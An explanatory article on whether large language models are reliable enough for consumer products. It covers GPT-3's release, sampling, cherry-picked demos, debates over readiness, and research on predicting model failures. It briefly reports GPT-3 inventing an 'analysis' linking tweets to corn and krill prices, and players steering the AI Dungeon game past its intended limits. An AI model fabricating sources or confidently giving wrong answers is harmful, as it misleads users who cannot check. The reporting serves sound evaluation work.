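# Whether large language models are reliable enough for consumer products, and how to judge readiness

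## How GPT-3 raised the question

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous collection of writing, that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many tools for writing, programming and customer service. Whether such models are dependable enough to sell to the public became a practical question in 2020, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-3 and invited other firms to build products on it. GPT-3 could draft a believable news article or the code for a web page from a short request. It also got some easy questions wrong in equally good English, and nobody knew in advance which ones.

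### How a language model produces text

The text that a user supplies is the prompt. The program cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary how probable it is that this token comes next. It picks one, attaches it to the end of the text and computes again. In ChatGPT and similar models, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), this loop runs until the model predicts a stop, which ends the answer. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the same procedure in terms of conditional probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

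P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program usually picks the next token at random, in proportion to each candidate's probability, which engineers call sampling. In a simplified example, the text so far reads "The soup needs more" and there are only three possible continuations: "salt" at 60%, "pepper" at 30% and "time" at 10%. A setting called the temperature, T, sharpens or flattens these odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, "salt" rises to 78% and "time" drops to 2%. At T = 2, the three are at about 47%, 33% and 19%. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token.

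Two people who type the same words can get different answers. An early difference also affects the rest of the answer, because each token the program picks becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one.

Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Occasionally a rounding difference changes which token ranks first. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*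 reports that when the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters, it got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. Software that keeps the order of addition constant solves the problem but is somewhat slower. A repeatable answer can still be wrong, though, and a tester who tries a prompt once on an ordinary server has seen only one of the answers customers may get.

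A language model generates text without checking it against the world. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with two prompts. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it will probably continue with "the Shire". The first completion is a fact about the Moon and the second a fact about a novel, but the model produces both by finding words that are likely to follow. Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood. The likely continuation is still often true, because much of the training text is accurate, and Shanahan grants that a model stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. But the same process produces good grammar and an assured tone whether or not the content is sound, so a reader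 can't rely on them as signs of accuracy.

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes GPT-3's replies to a senseless question about what happens some days after Donald Trump tweets a particular word. One reply mentioned North Korea's dependence on foreign trade. Another said that "according to our analysis", which did not exist, such tweets were followed three days later by a high price of corn and a low price of krill. Later, GPT-3 gave the same sensible reply every time it received the question, saying that no such link is known.

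### The release in 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. Its size drew attention, but the new way people could use it mattered more to business. Earlier systems typically needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new job. With GPT-3, a user could put an instruction in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model would continue the pattern. Used this way, it correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, without looking anything up. It also wrote short news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones.

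On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The announcement (OpenAI, 2020) offered a "text in, text out" service for "virtually any English language task", and added that success generally varied with the complexity of the task. OpenAI wrote that it could not anticipate all the consequences, so it began with a private trial and required a review of each application before launch. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020) reported in July that the company wanted outside developers to help it explore what GPT-3 could do.

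Developers shared their GPT-3 demos publicly. Sharif Shameem gave the API a description of a website layout, and his app rendered the reply as a page. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* collected this and many similar examples. Synced (2020) pointed to a list that included an all-purpose spreadsheet function, a recipe creator and a writer of comedy sketches. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API by 22 September, when it announced a licence for Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already tweeted that the hype was "way too much".

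In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues reported that the model's longer texts sometimes repeated themselves, lost coherence or contradicted what came before. The model had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, even though it did very well on trivia. They also warned that its decisions were hard to interpret, that it reproduced biases in its training text, and that its confidence on unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily match its accuracy.

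Brown and colleagues also observed that a disinformation bot that produces gibberish 1% of the time still needs a person to filter its output, which limits how far the operation can grow. The same limit applies to honest businesses. Last Week in AI's *The Inherent Limitations of GPT-3* concluded that the model was commercially unusable wherever one bad output in a hundred was unacceptable. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications in March 2021 and an average of 4.5 billion generated words a day. If an answer runs to 100 words, that is 45 million answers a day, and a 1% error rate would mean 450,000 bad ones.

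### Nothing to test against

A company can test ordinary software against its specification. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. Sorting a list has both. A programmer receives the requirement "put these numbers in ascending order", writes the code, runs it on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 and checks the output. With a language model, the user types the request and the numbers together, and that sentence is the only specification.

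One sentence is enough to specify sorting, but not most of what people type. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" leaves open whether the traveller means Venice in Italy or California, Paris in France or Texas, and a car or a plane. "What is the longest river in the world?" is clear, but the person who asks it probably cannot tell that "Mississippi" is wrong. Stoica and colleagues point out that nobody can determine whether a program performed a task correctly if the task was not well specified.

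GPT-3 differed from ordinary software in scope. A word processor has a limited set of functions, each with an intended result, whereas GPT-3 accepted any English text and nobody had written down what it should return. A tester could try prompts and judge the replies one by one, but there was no standard that the model as a whole could pass or fail. Most ordinary programs also have incomplete specifications, and their tests skip some paths through the code; formal proofs are for systems like reactor controls, where failure is ruinous. Randomness was not the obstacle, since engineers specify random systems precisely and check them with statistics.

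Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers may release a system without knowing how it behaves on inputs they have not tried. They added that no standards for safe deployment existed. In March 2021, nine months after it started selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI published a post inviting developers to look for capabilities of the model "yet to be discovered".

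A firm could still write a specification for its own, narrower product. OpenAI encouraged this, and suggested limits on topics, filters on output and a human check before anything reached the public. But users could still take a narrow product outside its intended purpose. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, used a version of GPT-3 with extra training for role-play. Ganguli and colleagues report that players who found the right inputs got it to discuss any topic they liked.

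### Capability, reliability and the map of failures

A recipe app, one of the uses that appeared in GPT-3's first summer, illustrates the difference between capability and reliability. Capability is what a model can do at its best or on average, and developers usually report it as the share of test tasks solved. If 95 of 100 test requests produce a dish worth eating, the app is capable. Reliability is how steadily and predictably it works. A reliable app gives the same safe cooking time for chicken from one day to the next, however the customer words the request. It indicates when it is unsure, as it might be about an unfamiliar fish, and its failures may ruin a meal but don't cause serious illness.

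A failure mode is a recurring kind of error, such as doubling every ingredient except the baking powder when a customer of a recipe app wants to serve eight. A map of failures is advance knowledge of which kinds of input the model handles well and which it handles badly. If the app's developers know that it is reliable for weeknight dinners but gives dangerous instructions for home canning, they can disable canning and sell the app without it.

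GPT-3's arithmetic shows that a model can be capable at a task but still far from reliable. Ganguli and colleagues report that it adds three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy. This is remarkable for a program that only predicts text, but consumers would not accept a pocket calculator that got one in five sums wrong.

What a known error rate implies depends on whether users know where the errors lie. Dale (2020), in the industry column *GPT-3*, disagreed with a journalist's advice not to trust all of the model's answers, replying that if you know you can't trust some of them, you can't trust any. That is right for a user who has no idea where the bad answers lie, but a user who does know can still use the others. This knowledge can go out of date. Anyone who had noted down GPT-3's nonsense about corn and krill had an incorrect record as soon as the model behind the API began to answer sensibly.

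### Why demonstrations mislead

The demonstrations of 2020 could not show where GPT-3 was reliable, because each was an output that somebody had chosen to show. Dale describes the usual method as running the same prompt a few times and keeping only the best result. *The Guardian* claimed in a headline that a robot had written an entire article, but its editors explained in a note that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had picked the best parts of each.

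Showing only the best samples hides how often a model fails. Dale cites the writer Gwern Branwen's estimate that GPT-3 needed about five samples of fiction to yield one worth showing off, where GPT-2 had needed a hundred. That was a real gain in capability. But if a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in five, someone who runs the prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting something to post, while a customer who runs it once has a 20% chance of a good result.

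The demonstrator chooses the task as well as which output to show. Shameem decided what kind of layout to describe, whereas a product has to handle whatever its users type, including misspellings, half-finished questions and requests its makers never imagined. A good demonstration shows that the model can do the task, but one success is little evidence of how often it will do so for other people.

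Many of the first products got around this by letting customers choose which output to use. The services that Dale lists drafted emails, advertising copy and job descriptions, and the user could edit or reject each draft. He was more worried about FitnessAI, which answered questions about exercise, because people who ask for advice often can't judge it. His rule was that the more a use depends on true output, the less suitable GPT-3 is for it. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis ran their own tests and also found that GPT-3 was not a reliable interpreter of the world.

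By 2026, GPT-3's successors were in mass-market products, including chat assistants such as ChatGPT, customer-service chatbots and tools that write text or code. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, found that hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) had become less common. The same report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), states that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but describes their performance as "jagged" because they still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

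## Three views on when a model is ready

Most people who debate whether a language model is ready to sell take one of three positions. Some would keep it off the market until its makers know how it fails and can limit the damage. Others would sell it now, but only for uses where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. The third position, which OpenAI has defended since 2020, is to release the model to a small group, watch for problems, fix them, and then give more people access. Companies can combine these positions, as OpenAI did in its early rules for GPT-3 products.

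### Hold back until failures are known and bounded

The argument for waiting starts with the kind of mistake GPT-3 made. In August 2020, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and founder of two AI companies, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, tested the model on everyday reasoning. OpenAI had put off their requests for access while granting it widely to the media, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Most prompts were openings of very short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

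Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 results. They counted a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, as a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and as flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible. There were 71 successes, 16 flawed answers and 70 failures, spread over nine kinds of reasoning:

| Kind of reasoning | Example of a prompt | Success | Flawed | Failure |
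|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Drinking juice with bleach in it | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical | Getting a wide table through a doorway | 17 | 4 | 22 |
| Time | Catching a train after a meeting | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Space | Fitting a china plate into a box | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Perception | Watching an eclipse from the Moon | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Psychological | Taking a test without having studied | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Social | Dressing for court when your suit is stained | 16 | 4 | 10 |
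| Tracking people and things | Finding clothes left at the dry cleaner's | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | Counting the trophies on a shelf | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts under two sets of settings. At temperature 0, 48 of 82 answers were successes, 5 were flawed and 29 were failures. At temperature 0.7, with other settings that excluded the least likely tokens and discouraged repetition, 23 of 75 were successes, 11 were flawed and 41 were failures. The questions were nearly the same in both runs, so the change in settings probably explains most of the gap. A developer who raised the temperature to get livelier prose would also have got more nonsense.

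None of these figures is an error rate for GPT-3. Marcus and Davis wrote questions they expected to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, and threw out the ones it handled well. The collection also contains near-duplicates. Marcus and Davis call the totals "essentially meaningless" and ask other researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark.

The individual answers are more useful. GPT-3 failed all eight questions about what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse, which a developer could record as a known weakness. Other failures followed no pattern that a developer could have used. GPT-3 worked out that six frogs, minus two, plus three, make seven, but answered 15 when someone with 15 trophies sold five and added one. It gave a garbled answer to a question about jury selection when the prompt ended with a stray space, and answered correctly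 once the space was removed.

Defenders of GPT-3 replied that users could often get the right answer by rewording the question. Marcus and Davis agreed in their article about the tests, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), that this was possible. When they presented the juice question as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, with a long introduction, GPT-3 chose the safe one. But they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. A user who keeps rewording the question until GPT-3 says that grape juice is harmless must already know that it is, and so doesn't need GPT-3's answer.

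The next premise comes from engineering. In fields where failure kills people, the makers of a machine have to show how it can fail before the public uses it. In *New Paper*, a post introducing their research on the reliability of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as purchases), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that companies consider doing the same. An agent that works unattended would have to meet set reliability thresholds before it left the test environment, as an aircraft needs a certificate before it enters service. They point out that a reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions require a shutdown, that nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a plant can fail and assign a probability to each, and that aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. These practices can't rule out failure,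 but they give engineers a stated limit on how often catastrophic failures may happen.

The usual test scores for language models give no such limit, because they are averages. The forum post *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) contrasts these averages with the worst-case standard that people apply to driving. There is about one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. A commenter objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, since they can correct most mistakes with the next turn of the wheel. That criticism of the figure is fair, but a model with a good average score can still fail very badly in the worst case.

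The same post applies this to McDonald's, which serves 70 million people a day. If an employee's racist outburst at a customer makes the news about once a year, and the press reports one in ten such incidents, a language model would have to offend no more than one customer in 2.5 billion to match the staff. The writer had worked on AI for the company's drive-through, and reports that the project did not let the language model generate any text. People approved every spoken line in advance and added it by hand.

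But a strict requirement that failures be known and bounded might keep a general assistant off the market forever, because nobody can list every possible failure of a product that accepts any text. Waiting also deprives people of a tool that would have helped them on most days.

Supporters of waiting can answer that a company doesn't need the whole list if it narrows the product until the remaining failures are tolerable, as the drive-through project did, or makes the product decline requests when its confidence is low. For agents that act alone in high-stakes settings, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable errors would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they expect each additional nine to be about as hard to reach as the one before. These limits work for a drive-through but help much less with a general assistant, whose appeal is that people can ask it anything.

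### Release where errors are cheap or easy to check

Phone keyboards often suggest wrong words, but few people would call them unfit for sale. Search engines don't guarantee that the pages they list are accurate, and people use machine translation even though it makes basic mistakes. Those who would release language models for similar purposes argue that the harm done by an error depends on what happens after it. A model with a known error rate might therefore be ready for one product years before it is ready for another.

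People accept errors in the three precedents for different reasons. Users can catch the errors of a keyboard or a search engine themselves. Someone typing a message already knows which word they want, so they spot a bad suggestion at a glance, and someone using a search engine can compare several pages. A traveller who reads a translated menu can't check the translation, but the worst likely outcome is a meal they don't enjoy. Careful people hire a translator for a contract in a foreign language because they can't check the translation themselves and a mistake could do serious harm.

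Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a tool helps a person who then decides, from automation, where the tool acts on its own. A coding assistant that sometimes suggests a poor variable name is a nuisance, but an agent that runs an industrial plant and behaves differently from day to day is unacceptable. Tools that help a person get what they call a reliability "discount", because someone reviews the output. Consistency would even be a defect in some of these tools, such as a writing assistant that produced the same story every time. They count customer-service bots as automation. A customer reads each reply but usually can't tell whether the bot has described the company's refund policy correctly.

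Driverless cars show how far apart the two can be. Five teams' vehicles completed a desert race without drivers in 2005. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began testing on public roads without a safety driver in 2017. For much of the time between those dates, the cars could already do a good deal of the driving with a person at the wheel to catch their mistakes.

OpenAI has written similar distinctions into its rules. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, describes an app that answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied, a use so narrow that it was "almost-always approvable" under OpenAI's guidelines. On OpenAI's developer forum, someone replying in the thread *Is it allowed if I use the API* told a developer that an open-ended chatbot would not be allowed, because people might become attached to it, misuse it or ask it for medical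 or legal advice. The rules on chatbots have since changed, but a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 2025 still prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as medicine, law, credit, housing and employment.

A short formula makes the argument more exact. Let e be the model's error rate, v the value to the user of a right answer, d the share of errors that the user catches, and L the loss from one error that slips through. A right answer comes with probability 1 − e and is worth v. An error that the user misses comes with probability e(1 − d) and costs L. If an error that the user catches costs nothing, then on average

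net value per use = (1 − e)v − e(1 − d)L

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, a right answer is worth $2 and a missed error costs $100. The right answers contribute 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 per use. If users catch 90% of the errors, the missed ones cost 0.05 × 0.10 × $100 = $0.50, and the product is worth $1.40 per use. If users of the same model catch only half, the missed errors cost $2.50 and the product loses $0.60 per use. The product breaks even when users catch 62% of the errors.

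The cost of a missed error matters as much as how often users catch errors. If a missed error costs $5, as it might in a clumsy but harmless email, the product is worth $1.65 per use even if users catch no errors. If it costs $100,000, as a serious injury might, users would have to catch more than 99.96% of errors for the product to break even. Between these extremes, the case for release depends on d, the share of errors users catch, and a company that has not measured d does not know whether its product does more good than harm.

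Checking also takes time, which the formula leaves out. For a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, three minutes of checking costs $1.50, more than the gain in the favourable case. The formula also counts only the user's gains and losses, so it leaves out the harm to others when, for example, a student is pleased with an essay that misinforms its readers. Because the formula gives an average, a product can show a net gain while ruining a few people, which is the outcome supporters of certification want to prevent.

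Critics of this approach mainly doubt that users can or will do the checking, which was Dale's worry about the fitness app. A company may also assign the checking to people who can't do it, such as someone who turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't afford a lawyer. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 reported that OpenAI had updated its policies to say that users should not rely on ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

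Defenders can reply that d depends partly on design. A product can quote the passage it relied on, so the user only has to read two sentences, or it can run a piece of code and show the result. It can hold back an email until the sender approves it. A company can plant known errors in a trial, count how many the users notice, and drop the uses where they notice too few. This is a good reply for a narrow product, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant, where the same person may ask for a limerick and then for the right dose of a child's medicine, and will probably not check the second answer any more carefully than the first.

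### Release in stages and learn from use

OpenAI argues for staged release because real users do things that no tester would think of, so some failures appear only after release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can see some of these failures and shut off access if needed. If the first group of users is small, the harm done before the company reacts should be small too.

This reasoning shaped the sale of GPT-3 from the start. OpenAI said in 2020 that offering the model through an API and widening access over time was safer than publishing it, because a company cannot adjust access to a published model that turns out to be harmful. Before an application went live, reviewers asked whether its use was supported, how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval,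 further questions or a refusal. In March 2021 it also required developers to adopt safeguards such as usage limits, user testing or a human check before launch. A two-day review could cover a product's purpose and safeguards, but could hardly establish how often its answers were wrong.

OpenAI then loosened the controls step by step. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, though according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) it still reviewed applications before they went live. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT to the public.

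OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned in the first two years. It had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many for other purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it thought long misleading articles were the main danger, but found in a pilot with longer texts that the caps had little effect on violations. Existing academic tests often failed to reflect the problems OpenAI saw in practice, so it built its own.

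Developers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3. OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first thought of the model as an internal research project. It said it had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

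This is good evidence that release reveals unexpected misuse, but much weaker evidence that it reveals ordinary mistakes. Spam leaves traces that a company can search for, such as one account sending thousands of similar requests. But someone who believes a wrong answer about a tax deadline doesn't complain, and the exchange looks like any other in the company's records. A company learns from such errors only if somebody notices them, so staged release, like the value formula, depends partly on users catching mistakes.

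OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a broader reason for the company's approach. OpenAI once imagined that very powerful AI would arrive in a single jump, so it was cautious with early systems and initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with the developer learning from each one how to make the next one safe. On this assumption, it writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and the public has time to adapt. If a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

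The argument is weaker if progress comes in jumps, because lessons from one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a more recent statement, puts more weight on the early stages. It describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The paper concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises the company's safeguards by stage: research in sealed-off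 environments, then use by staff, then release to outsiders. This order is supposed to ensure that employees encounter a new model's failures before outsiders do.

The public eventually encounters the failures that remain, however, and opponents of staged release object that people are harmed so that the company can learn. Suppose one answer in 10,000 does real harm. A trial in which 1,000 people ask ten questions a day for a week produces 70,000 answers, about seven of them harmful. With 10 million users, the same product would give 10,000 harmful answers a day. The trial is clearly the better way to find out, but about seven people would still be harmed, possibly without knowing they were part of a test. A rarer failure, occurring once in 10 million answers, would almost certainly not show up in the trial but would happen about ten times a day at full scale.

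New medicines also reach people in stages, but volunteers consent to the risk and a regulator decides whether the trial may continue. In OpenAI's accounts of its own releases, the company decides when to widen access, and it earns money when it does. A release can also harm people who never used the product. In 2022, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may benefit the people who publish it but worsen the information everyone else reads.

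OpenAI replies that holding back also harms people, since they go without the benefits and developers learn their lessons later, when models are more powerful and mistakes do more harm. It also accepts that some harm will occur whatever a developer does. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* advises developers to document known weaknesses for this reason. A published list would at least let customers decide which risks to take, but it can't include the failures nobody has found yet, which are the reason for releasing in stages.

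By September 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards the aviation model. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs on the most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers only training, so an assistant could meet its requirements and still give customers wrong answers about their tax.

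### The questions of fact between them

Part of the disagreement is about values. Evidence can't determine how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it, or whether a large benefit to many users makes up for a disaster for a few. But the three camps also disagree on factual questions about language models and their users, which researchers can investigate.

Marcus and Davis thought nobody could predict which inputs a model would get wrong. If someone could, a developer could block those inputs and sell the model for the rest, and much of the case for holding it back would disappear. A model that detected its own doubtful answers and withheld them would also weaken that case, because it would make fewer errors and alert users to the questions it might get wrong.

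The camps also differ over whether more capable models are more dependable. If they are, a company that delays release may not have to wait long, and one that releases now can expect its product to fail less often with each new version. Rabanser and colleagues believe reliability lags behind capability and will remain a barrier unless developers work on it separately.

Supporters of certification and supporters of staged release disagree largely about what testing can do. If laboratory tests can find the serious failures, or at least establish a maximum rate for them, a company has little excuse for letting its customers discover them. Otherwise, some exposure to real users is unavoidable, and the remaining questions are how many people to include, what warning to give them, and who can stop the release.

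The share of errors that reviewers catch decides whether a product that relies on human review is ready. In the worked example, that share had to be above 62%.

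## Whether anyone can predict which inputs a model will get wrong

How hard a question seems to people predicts a language model's mistakes much less well than it predicts another person's. It works fairly well for people because, for example, anyone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add. A language model may get an easy question wrong even if it can answer harder ones, so users can't safely trust its answers to simple questions and check only the others. Researchers have built statistical predictors of these failures, and the best are useful but still miss many.

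### Where people expect errors

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the mismatch between what people find hard and what models get wrong might shrink over time. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that it had grown. They studied several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science BLOOM. The tasks included adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, converting information such as dates into another format, and questions about places and science.

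People could predict errors to some extent. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, models were less accurate on tasks people considered difficult. But they also made mistakes on simple tasks, so there was no "safe zone" in which a user could stop checking. Newer models improved mainly on the difficult tasks, which widened the gap between their results and people's expectations.

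The newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline a question, and unlike people, they did not decline more often as questions got harder. Phrasing that worked on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones, so users could not rely on a good prompt to work on other tasks.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published examples from four models that the paper could not cover. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". OpenAI's o1-mini worked on one very hard problem for 103 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

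More recent models still fail on some puzzles that most people solve, and solve some that people get wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa" in word puzzles, while models missed them over 92% of the time. The models use these common words correctly in ordinary text. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a set of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and could not find a single cause.

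Extra reasoning seems to weaken the link between how hard a problem is for people and how hard it is for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used problems from an American school mathematics competition, with exam results showing how hard each one was for students. They gave the problems to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that can do more or less reasoning before it answers, and used its internal activity to estimate how hard each problem was for the model. With little reasoning, these estimates correlated at about 0.65 with the students' difficulty scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With a lot of reasoning, the correlation fell to about 0.45. The model was now solving many problems that students find hard, so a problem's difficulty for students was a weaker guide to whether the model would fail.

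Experts can still judge well which inputs a model will get wrong on some tasks. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and human experts rated how difficult and feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the predictions that experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy.

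Newer models also remain sensitive to small changes in a request, though the best ones much less so. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that covers ten closely related versions of each request. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% under the stricter score, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. A list of the topics that a model like Qwen3-32B handles well would do little to predict which requests it will get wrong, because it can succeed on one version of a request and fail on another.

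### How people extend trust from one answer to another

Most users try some questions, see how the model does and decide what else to ask it, without working out how hard each question is. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how someone who has seen a model answer one question estimates its chance of answering a different question correctly.

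The function matters because it affects which questions a model receives. A conventional test fixes the mix of questions in advance. Let p(x) be the share of question x in that mix, f(x) the model's answer, and t(x, f(x)) a score that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's accuracy on the test is

Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

If people send a model the questions they believe it can answer, the mix depends on the model. Vafa and colleagues write h(x|f) for the share of question x among those that people send to model f. Its accuracy in use is then

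Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x))

Suppose one model correctly answers everything that another does, and more besides. On any fixed test, the stronger model must score at least as well. In use it can score worse, because people may send it different questions. Vafa and colleagues give an example from mathematics, which works out as follows with 50 questions on each topic:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
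| Arithmetic | 50 right | 50 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 50 right |
| Accuracy on all 150 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user sends | Arithmetic only | All 150 |
| Accuracy on the questions sent | 100% | 67% |

The first user has found the weaker model's limits. The second sees a model solve multivariable calculus and reasonably assumes that it can also do single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The stronger model gives twice as many right answers as the weaker one, but it also gives 50 wrong ones. If a right answer is worth $2, the second user comes out ahead of the first only if a wrong answer costs less than $2 on average. A user who knew about the gap could leave out single-variable calculus and get 100 right answers out of 100.

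Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and economics to logic puzzles, and produced 18,972 judgements. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, most people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's minds.

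BERT could predict people's reactions to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.81 for whether a belief would change. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen changed belief higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change a belief after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%).

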